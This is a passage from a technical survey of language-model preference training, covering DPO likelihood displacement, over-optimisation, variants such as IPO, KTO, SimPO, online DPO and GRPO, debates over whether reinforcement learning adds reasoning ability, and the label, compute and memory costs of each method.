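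Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, measured the effect in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to use a single token to indicate whether it agreed. They trained three models to imitate the preferred token, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

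| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% to 77% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | "Yes", "yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
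| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "no", "never", other forms of "sure" |

The size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm. Llama-3-8B's probability of answering "Yes" fell almost to zero, but other forms of the same word, such as "yes", took its place. The harmful shifts occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

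Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that represent tokens in a language model. When training on a single pair, DPO favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If both tokens express a refusal, much of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with refusing. It can even favour agreement. The analysis makes the simplifying assumption that the model's internal states are freely adjustable, but it led to the CHES score, a useful measure of similarity between longer answers. The score compares the model's internal states while it processes the two answers.

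They tested the score on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The more similar the two answers in each pair were by this score, the more training lowered the probability of the chosen answers. Training on the least similar pairs raised that probability. Edit distance, which measures how much of the text differs, did not predict the drops in probability.

When the same team used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, displacement made them refuse fewer. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. The team preferred refusals and used a reward model to choose between answers with the same label. Because the models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct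 and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Results on held-out prompts were similar. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the most distinct answers raised the refusal rates. Adding to the loss an imitation term that directly rewards raising the chosen answer's probability also prevented the drop, but raised the rates less.

The effect also appears in ordinary preference training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell on test data as well as training data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and found that probability became concentrated on outputs the model was already confident about. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described displacement as a critical issue for methods of this kind.

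The probability of the chosen answers can fall during DPO without making the policy worse. Many developers train the reference model to imitate the chosen answers before they start DPO. That model already gives those answers high probability, so almost any move away from it will lower their probability on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that answer quality improved at first as the chosen answers became less likely, then got worse after a certain point. Razin and colleagues think that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction training, given how well DPO has worked there. The chosen answer's probability is therefore a poor test of quality on its own, and developers also need to look at what the policy writes.

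### What DPO gives up

DPO has no separate scorer for new answers, and its loss uses only the answers in the dataset. A developer could still compute the implicit reward of a new answer from the policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a policy can usefully label its own answers this way. The later study of direct alignment algorithms (its name for DPO and related methods) gives some reason to doubt that it can, because it found little or no correlation between how accurately DPO's implicit reward ranked pairs and how good the policy's answers were.

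Offline DPO also lacks exploration. The policy learns only from the differences within existing pairs, so training never reinforces a new answer that is better than anything in the dataset. The policy may still generalise to better answers, but training never tests whether it has. If it starts producing a new kind of bad answer halfway through training, the dataset may contain no pair that discourages it.

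DPO also has weak control over answers outside its dataset. In classic RLHF, the KL penalty applies to answers the policy has just written, so the policy is penalized if it starts producing strange text. DPO has no such term, and beta affects the policy only through the log-ratios of answers in the dataset. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 0.5 requires a log-ratio gap of 5, and with beta at 0.01 it requires a gap of 50.

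A small example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows how loose this control is. A prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains two comparisons of the first and second answers, with opposite results. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats these two answers equally. A policy that gives each of them 50% meets this condition, but so does one that gives almost all the probability to the third answer, which appears in neither comparison, and splits the rest equally between the first two. In a slightly larger artificial task, with a single preference between two sequences, DPO and two related methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

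Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) generalise the problem in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, proving that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. An optimal policy for that objective gives every answer in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Most prompts come with only two answers, so this condition will usually hold. Training may stop well before reaching an optimal policy, but the proof still means that minimising the DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference model on answers outside the dataset.

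### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one of their training runs and asked whether over-optimisation might be the cause. The study of direct alignment algorithms tested for over-optimisation systematically, training models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of beta for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

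For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. In the runs that allowed the most movement, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best only a quarter of the way through its first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest under the same settings and began to over-optimise almost immediately. Correcting for length, a feature DPO tends to exaggerate, changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

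Gao and colleagues' formula fits these results too, but a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fits about as well, so the fit isn't evidence that both declines have the same cause. DPO doesn't query a scorer during training, and the study instead attributes DPO's decline to the many policies that fit the pairs equally well, some of which favour answers outside the data.

Pipano and colleagues saw a larger decline when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same kind of summaries, with beta at 0.01. GPT-4 picked the trained model's summaries over the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Among the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three.

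These experiments use fairly small models, mostly one task and GPT-4 as the judge, so they don't show where a large chat model's performance would peak. In the study of direct alignment algorithms, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward tracked the win rate closely, so the DPO loss doesn't reliably indicate when to stop training. A developer has to generate answers at several checkpoints and have a person or another model judge them.

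### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO. IPO, KTO and SimPO each drop a different assumption.

IPO (identity preference optimization) aims for a fixed margin, whereas DPO always rewards a bigger one. Most datasets record one judgement per pair, so the chosen answer appears to win every time, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a win probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.31 at a margin of 1 to 0.007 at a margin of 5. The IPO loss is the squared distance from the target margin. In the version used by the study of direct alignment algorithms, it is (margin − 1)², which is 0 at a margin of 1 and 16 at a margin of 5. In that study, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same beta and was less prone to over-optimisation. However, it doesn't prevent displacement,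 as Razin and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their experiments with IPO.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains on single answers marked as good or bad instead of pairs. These marks can come from users' thumbs up or down. Because there is no second answer whose log-ratio can be subtracted, KTO compares the answer's log-ratio with a reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. Training pushes the log-ratios of good answers above this point and those of bad answers below it, and the push weakens for answers already far on the right side. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO suffers from displacement.

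SimPO (simple preference optimization), from Meng, Xia and Chen in 2024, trains without a reference model. It scores an answer by the policy's average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. It uses the average because each additional token lowers an answer's total log-probability. If a 20-token answer has a total of −20 and a 10-token answer has a total of −15, the shorter one has the higher total, but the longer one has the higher average, at −1 against −1.5. Without a reference model, SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Pipano and colleagues note that SimPO can be viewed as DPO with a separate beta for each answer, set by the answer's length.

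Pipano and colleagues' variant, SquaredPO, replaces the KL penalty with a different measure of distance. In effect, an answer's beta rises as its probability falls, so an answer at half its reference probability has twice the usual beta. In their main experiment, chosen answers still became less likely, but by less than with DPO. Only 4.21% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass kept doing so through all four. After the fourth pass, the policy still won 51.0% of comparisons with the original model. DPO did slightly better on standard benchmarks after one pass, though they used typical DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO.

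### Online DPO

Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but trains on newly generated pairs instead of a fixed dataset. The current policy writes two or more answers to each prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and training updates the policy on that pair. The updated policy then writes the next answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes DPO itself this way, with a human expert ranking two answers sampled from the current policy.

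Developers can collect new answers after every update or after a longer round of training. They often call the second approach iterative DPO. They also choose whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest policy after each round. Replacing it lets the policy improve further over several rounds, but beta then restrains only how far the policy moves within each round, not its total distance from the original model.

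Sampling new answers from the current policy during training restores much of what offline DPO lacks. When the policy produces a better answer, the judge can mark it as chosen. If a bad answer has become more likely, the policy will probably produce it sooner or later, and the judge can mark it as rejected.

However, someone or something has to judge each new pair. People are too slow for a long training run, so developers typically use a reward model, an LLM judge or, where the task allows it, a program that checks answers. Online DPO still avoids PPO's critic, but it loses the advantage of training without a judge and brings back the risk of reward hacking.

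Sampling from the policy doesn't prevent displacement either. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, each model wrote its own pairs before training, and most pairs contained two answers of the same kind. Repeated rounds could make this more common, since a policy that has learned to refuse will more often give two refusals to the same prompt. A developer can sample more answers per prompt and keep only pairs that clearly differ, but this requires generating more text and judging more answers.

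## GRPO: scoring several answers to the same prompt

GRPO trains on the whole group of answers sampled for a prompt, whereas online DPO often samples several but trains on only two. Shao and colleagues developed the method for DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It became widely known in 2025 through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company.

### The algorithm

Shao and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with the group's average score for two reasons. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the finished answer, while the critic has to predict accurately at every token.

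For each prompt, the policy generates *G* answers, and the judge gives them the scores *r*₁ to *r_G*. The advantage of answer *i* is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their mean. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. For each token, GRPO then takes PPO's clipped objective and subtracts a KL penalty:

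$$\min\big(\rho\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D$$

GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens of each answer, then averages the results over the *G* answers, and training maximises the final figure. Here ρ is the same token ratio as in PPO. *D* estimates the KL penalty for a single token as *q* − log *q* − 1, where *q* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If a token is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, *q* is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. GRPO keeps the KL penalty as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward, as InstructGPT's training did, so the penalty doesn't affect the advantages.

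GRPO uses the group of answers in place of PPO's critic, but it still needs something to score each answer. DeepSeekMath used a learned reward model, which the team built on its own 7-billion-parameter base model. Even in their experiments comparing training methods, where a rule could check each final answer, Shao and colleagues used the rule to label training data for a reward model, which then scored the policy's answers.

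DeepSeekMath also points out that group scoring suits learned reward models. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so all the answers to one question may score higher than the answers to another without being better. Subtracting the group's mean removes this offset.

The main DeepSeekMath run used about 144,000 questions, 64 answers to each and a beta of 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). The run's questions related only to these two benchmarks, but the model also improved on all the others in the evaluation.

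In a variant called process supervision, the reward model scores each step of the reasoning. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it, so tokens in the same answer can have different advantages. This worked better than a single final score in tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Shao and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data, and resetting the reference model to the current policy. Most of the improvement from two such rounds came in the first.

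### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths question, and a program gives 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the six wrong ones. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so each of the two correct answers is pushed up more strongly than each of the six wrong ones is pushed down.

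If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then adds nothing to the policy update, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the weights. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the waste with groups of eight, where a hard question gets no correct answers and an easy one gets more attempts than it needs.

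If the policy solves a question 10% of the time, eight independent attempts will all fail 43% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, eight attempts all fail 92% of the time, and 64 attempts all fail 53% of the time. Larger groups therefore let the policy learn from harder questions, but they require generating more text.

DAPO, a GRPO variant that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps sampling until each training batch is full of questions with both correct and wrong answers. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) similarly collects answers with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updates the policy only when there are enough of them. With either method, a question the policy never gets right still contributes nothing to training.

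A learned reward model rarely gives every answer exactly the same score, so it almost always produces some advantage, which isn't necessarily better. If it scores two answers 0.52 and the other six 0.50, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, as if the two were correct and the rest wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a tiny difference into a full-sized update. This helps when the reward model ranks answers correctly but gives them very similar scores, which slows ordinary policy updates, but it also trains the policy on noise when the small difference is only noise.

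### Biases and corrections

The division also changes how much each question counts. In the table, a group's weight measures how strongly it pushes the policy towards correct answers. The weight is the share of the group's answers that are correct, multiplied by each correct answer's advantage.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Group's weight | Weight without the division |
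|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the weight of an evenly split group from 2.3 to 1.5 times that of a group with one correct answer. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the effect for a question with two possible answers and a very large group. If the policy gives one answer with probability *p*, the division makes the gradient proportional to 1/√(*p*(1−*p*)), which is 2 when *p* is 50% and about 10 when it is 1% or 99%. The extra weight may be desirable for very hard questions, but it applies equally to questions that the policy almost always answers correctly.

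Answer length causes another bias. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a long answer gets a smaller share of the advantage. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.0058 in a 100-token answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. GRPO therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and among correct answers it favours the short ones.

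Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes both divisions. The advantage is the score minus the group's mean, and every token has the same weight regardless of the answer's length. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves out the standard deviation, describing this as recent practice, but still averages over each answer's tokens.

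DAPO keeps the standard deviation but averages the loss over all the tokens in the group together, so a token in a long answer counts as much as one in a short answer. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), this version is now the standard GRPO loss in commonly used training software, including the TRL library. Many runs described simply as GRPO may therefore not use the original formula.

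DAPO also changes the clip. With ε at 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% before sampling new answers doesn't improve GRPO's objective any further. A token with a probability of 80% can go up to 96%, but one with a probability of 1% can only reach 1.2%. DAPO sets separate lower and upper limits, and a higher upper limit lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. *PR2* (2026) adopts this version and calls it Clip-Higher.

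Another mismatch in GRPO is that the judge scores whole answers, but GRPO computes and clips a separate ratio for every token. GSPO, from Zheng and colleagues in 2025, addresses this by using a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it clips either all of an answer or none of it. Suppose a correct four-token answer has token ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. GRPO would clip only the first token. GSPO would give the answer a ratio of 1.02 and clip all of it, because Zheng and colleagues set limits within about 0.0004 of 1, much narrower than GRPO's. GSPO does not correct the length bias, because the geometric mean also spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens.

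The corrections have made only a small difference in some tests. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) trained a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with several methods and tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 33.5 before training, 40.0 after GRPO, 41.2 after DAPO and 39.0 after Dr. GRPO. In two comparisons in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), Dr. GRPO was 0.7 points ahead of GRPO when the model had one attempt at each problem, and the two were level when it had 256. Switching to one of these variants is unlikely to improve accuracy much by itself.

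### Whether GRPO is DPO in another form

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO turns out to be a comparison between correct and wrong answers. In the group of eight, a quarter of the answers are correct and have an advantage of 1.73, which gives a total weight of 0.43. The other three quarters have an advantage of −0.58, which gives −0.43. Because the two weights always match in size, Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, could rewrite the objective for each prompt, leaving out the KL penalty, as

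$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar\rho_{\mathrm{correct}}-\bar\rho_{\mathrm{wrong}}\big)$$

where *p* is the share of correct answers and the two terms in brackets are the average clipped ratios of the correct and wrong answers. The difference between two averages is also the average difference over every possible pair. Two correct and six wrong answers make twelve pairs, so GRPO behaves as if it were training on twelve preference pairs with equal weights. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* extends the result to graded scores, where the comparison is between answers above the group's mean and answers below it.

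*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that the GRPO and DPO gradients are both weighted averages of the same directions, with all weights positive. Each direction comes from a pair of answers, one correct and one wrong, and raises the log-probability of the correct answer while lowering that of the wrong one. The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards, updates based on whole answers and no clipping. The last assumption can hold in practice. DeepSeekMath made only one update after each round of sampling, so every ratio was still 1 and the clip had no effect.

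DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy learns to separate the two answers, whereas GRPO gives all the pairs in a group the same weight, even if one correct answer is already far more likely than the wrong ones and another is barely ahead. The contrastive paper describes this as a flaw. Its method, ConSPO, gives more weight to poorly separated answers and averaged 44.4 on the seven benchmarks, compared with GRPO's 40.0. ConSPO also replaces the clipped ratios with log-probabilities, so the weighting may explain only part of the gain.

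*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes the likeness between GRPO and DPO further. According to the summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), groups of two answers worked as well as groups of 16, because GRPO learns more from the contrast between good and bad answers than from a precise estimate of the average score. With two answers, the formula turns any two different scores into +1 and −1, however close they are. GRPO then uses only which answer was better, as DPO does.

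According to the guide, groups of two work best when the policy succeeds in 30% to 70% of its attempts. At a success rate of 50%, half of the pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer. At 10%, only 18% of pairs do, and both answers are wrong in 81%.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) argues that GRPO and DPO are provably different, and gives a counterexample. Four answers to a prompt, A to D, have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only A and B, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1, a margin of 2. With all four answers in the group, the mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation is 0.438, so A's advantage is 1.31 and B's is 0.40, a margin of 0.91. (Gaikwad rounds the standard deviation to 0.45 and gets 0.89, which doesn't affect the argument.) Adding C and D to the group more than halves the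 margin between A and B, whereas in DPO the margin between two answers never depends on a third.

B's advantage also changes sign, so training makes B less likely when A is the only other answer and more likely when C and D are present. The sign would change even without dividing by the standard deviation. The margin changes only because of that division, since subtracting the mean alone would leave it at 0.4 in both groups.

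These results are compatible because they rest on different standards for calling two methods the same. The proof of equivalence allows any positive weight on each pair, including one that depends on the rest of the group. Gaikwad requires a pair's weight to depend only on the prompt. GRPO does not meet this requirement even with right-or-wrong rewards, because the margin between a correct and a wrong answer is 2 in a group of two but 2.31 in a group of eight with two correct answers. Gaikwad cites *It Takes Two* as consistent with his finding, since that paper also identified normalisation within the group as a source of distinct behaviour.

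If a program marks answers right or wrong, GRPO and DPO push the policy in the same directions with different strengths, as long as both use the same answers and no clipping occurs. With graded scores and more than two answers, one method can push an answer's probability up while the other pushes it down. Even when the directions match, offline DPO is not equivalent to GRPO in practice, because only GRPO keeps sampling new answers.

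### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers also disagree about what GRPO teaches when it trains on checkable rewards. In their first experiments, Shao and colleagues compared DeepSeekMath before and after reinforcement learning. Training improved maj@*K*, which measures whether the most common of *K* answers is correct, but not pass@*K*, which measures whether at least one of the *K* is correct. They concluded that training seemed to increase the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce, without improving its fundamental capabilities.

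Training can make a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

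*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, it compares Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained on checkable rewards, mostly using GRPO. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

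With that many attempts, a model might reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, a competition with much harder problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass a series of tests.

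Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Six update rules, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results, so the effect isn't specific to GRPO. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. They limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration or interaction with an environment over several turns might widen it too.

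The shared objective helps to explain the pattern. With a beta of 0.04 and rewards of 1 and 0, the policy that maximises it multiplies the reference model's odds of giving a correct answer rather than a wrong one by about 70 billion. In principle, a correct answer that the reference model gives once in a billion attempts could become the policy's usual response. But GRPO reinforces only the answers it samples, and a group of 64 will almost never include one that rare.

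*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a stronger result about RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) in a simplified model, where the policy applies the same mix of solution strategies to every prompt. If algebra solves more of the prompts than drawing a diagram, training shifts the mix towards algebra, and success falls on the prompts that need a diagram. Once strategies specialise in this way, every update that raises average single-attempt accuracy lowers success on some prompt. If the losses reach the hardest prompts, the original model must outperform the trained one when both get enough attempts. A real language model can choose a different strategy after reading each prompt, so the title's claim that every gain brings a loss goes further than the theorem.

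Later experiments found smaller losses and some gains. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training Qwen3-14B, single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) counted lost and gained problems separately. After GRPO, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the original could, but it newly solved 5.4%. Comparing only the totals would hide most of these changes. The new solutions count against the strongest claim, that training adds nothing, although the original model might have found some of them with more attempts.

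*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) may reconcile the conflicting findings. It reports that models keep relying on features they learned before reinforcement learning, so they improve mainly on easy problems. Training on hard problems can extend what a model can solve, but it also makes the model forget how to solve some easier ones. Pass@*k* can rise where the model forgets little, as on tasks unlike its training data, but forgetting can cancel out the gains where it has trained heavily. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a model can gain abilities it didn't start with, if training follows a curriculum.

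Studies of how training changes models also give mixed evidence. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training altered a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested whether concentrating probability is enough to explain the improvement. It used power sampling, which favours answers that were already likely under the original model, and found that this didn't consistently reproduce the gain on AIME problems.

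A hybrid that replaced a few of the original model's token choices with the trained model's solved more problems within 256 attempts than the trained model did, and its answers were more varied. On average, 16 of the trained model's answers to an AIME problem had only 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the original model. In this experiment, at least, much of the lost variety came from changes the model didn't need in order to reason better.

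## What each method costs in labels, computing and memory

RLHF requires labels, computing to train the learned judge and to generate and score new answers, and enough GPU memory to hold all the models involved. Guides for practitioners often single out the judge as the reason RLHF is expensive, though it accounts for only part of the total.

### Labels and rubrics

The price of a human judgement depends mainly on how long it takes and who makes it. Crowd workers in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) earned £9 an hour, or about $12, for labelling TikTok comments for hate speech. Each label cost 8.3 cents, equivalent to 25 seconds of work at that wage. Comparing two long answers can take minutes, and a five-minute comparison would cost $1 at the same wage. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgement at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Balancing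 the Budget* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1 for labelling one example.

Judgements by language models are about a hundred times cheaper than human ones. Lambert puts the cost at less than 1 cent per label, *Balancing the Budget* estimates 0.1 to 1 cent, and labels from GPT-5.2 cost about 0.1 cents each in the hate-speech study. Lambert recommends that beginners try AI feedback first, though he expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually.

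Buying labels takes work that the price per label doesn't include. According to Lambert, a small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and typically lasts six weeks. Developers have to discard more data from early batches than from later ones, because the labelers are still learning what the developer wants. Developers also have to book maths and coding labelers weeks ahead, and may waste much of the data if they aren't ready to train on it when it arrives.

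RLHF and DPO can use the same preference pairs, so DPO doesn't save anything on labels. InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. At $10 per prompt, those rankings would cost $330,000 today. Both methods can also use free public pairs, but Lambert notes that comparisons work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related model. A developer who wants such comparisons has to buy new ones as the model changes. Meta, for example, collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

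GRPO with a program as the scorer needs known answers or tests instead of preference pairs. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used about 261,000 maths problems with known answers from a public collection. They left out proofs because they are hard to check, multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, and machine-written problems because their answers may be wrong. In a subject without such a collection, someone has to write the answers or tests.

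Expert-written rubrics are the most expensive labels. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, which comes to $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 model wrote rubrics for the same project at about 2 cents each. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked on each task in turn, and each earned $44.10 to $73.50 per task. The rubrics and reference answers for all 872 tasks cost about $154,000, or $177 per task.

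These projects wrote rubrics for testing models. So did HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that describes HealthBench, calls the cost of expert writing prohibitive. Training can need more prompts than testing. Rubrics for 12,500 prompts would cost about $369,000 at the clinicians' rate and $2.2 million at the lawyers' rate, but only $250 at o3's. In the clinical project's later experiments, o3's rubrics produced much the same ranking of AI systems as the clinicians' did, but this doesn't show they are good enough for training.

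Lambert notes that developers generally create a separate rubric for each training prompt, and that the cost adds up even when a model writes them. Some developers reduce this cost by starting from one general rubric for each subject.

### Training the judge

Fitting a reward model costs far less than buying the labels for it. *Balancing the Budget* fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 maths examples in about an hour, on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour. At the paper's prices, people would charge $5,000 to $10,000 to label that many examples, and a language model $10 to $100. (The paper gives the training cost as $0.00001 per example, but its own inputs work out at almost $0.0002, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

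Those runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model frozen. At the same rate, training a reward model on 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 answers, would cost about $35. Longer answers and training all the weights would raise the cost, but even a hundred times as much, $3,500, would be small next to the $100,000 for labels at $1 each.

Many developers don't train their own reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues scored answers to general instructions with Athene-RM-8B, a ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters. Lambert thinks developers who use a prompted language model as a judge generally don't need to train their own, unless the task involves a lot of private information.

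A ready-made judge can be a poor match for the policy, as in some of the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, answers grew longer during training because the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward longer answers. The team had to correct for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

### Memory

A model in training takes much more memory than a frozen one. In a common set-up, each trained parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 128 GB during training and 16 GB when frozen.

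The table applies this rule to each method, with every model at 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy and critic, 256 GB | Reference and reward models, 32 GB | 288 GB |
| PPO with a program | Policy and critic, 256 GB | Reference model, 16 GB | 272 GB |
| DPO | Policy, 128 GB | Reference model, 16 GB | 144 GB |
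| GRPO with a program | Policy, 128 GB | Reference model, 16 GB | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a judge | Policy, 128 GB | Reference model and judge, 32 GB | 160 GB |

Classic RLHF needs twice as much memory as DPO. Of the extra 144 GB, the critic takes 128 GB and the reward model takes 16 GB. GRPO has no critic, so even with a learned reward model it needs only 11% more memory than DPO.

These proportions change when the models differ in size. The largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters, while its critic and reward model had 6 billion each. By the same rule, the full set of models would take about 3,260 GB, of which the critic and reward model would use 3%. A large reward model would take a larger share. The 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* would take 144 GB even when frozen, which is more than training an 8-billion-parameter policy takes.

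Developers can also avoid keeping the 16 GB reference model in memory during training. GRPO doesn't need a reference model if the developer drops the KL penalty. In offline DPO, the answers and the reference model never change, so a developer can compute the reference probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model before training.

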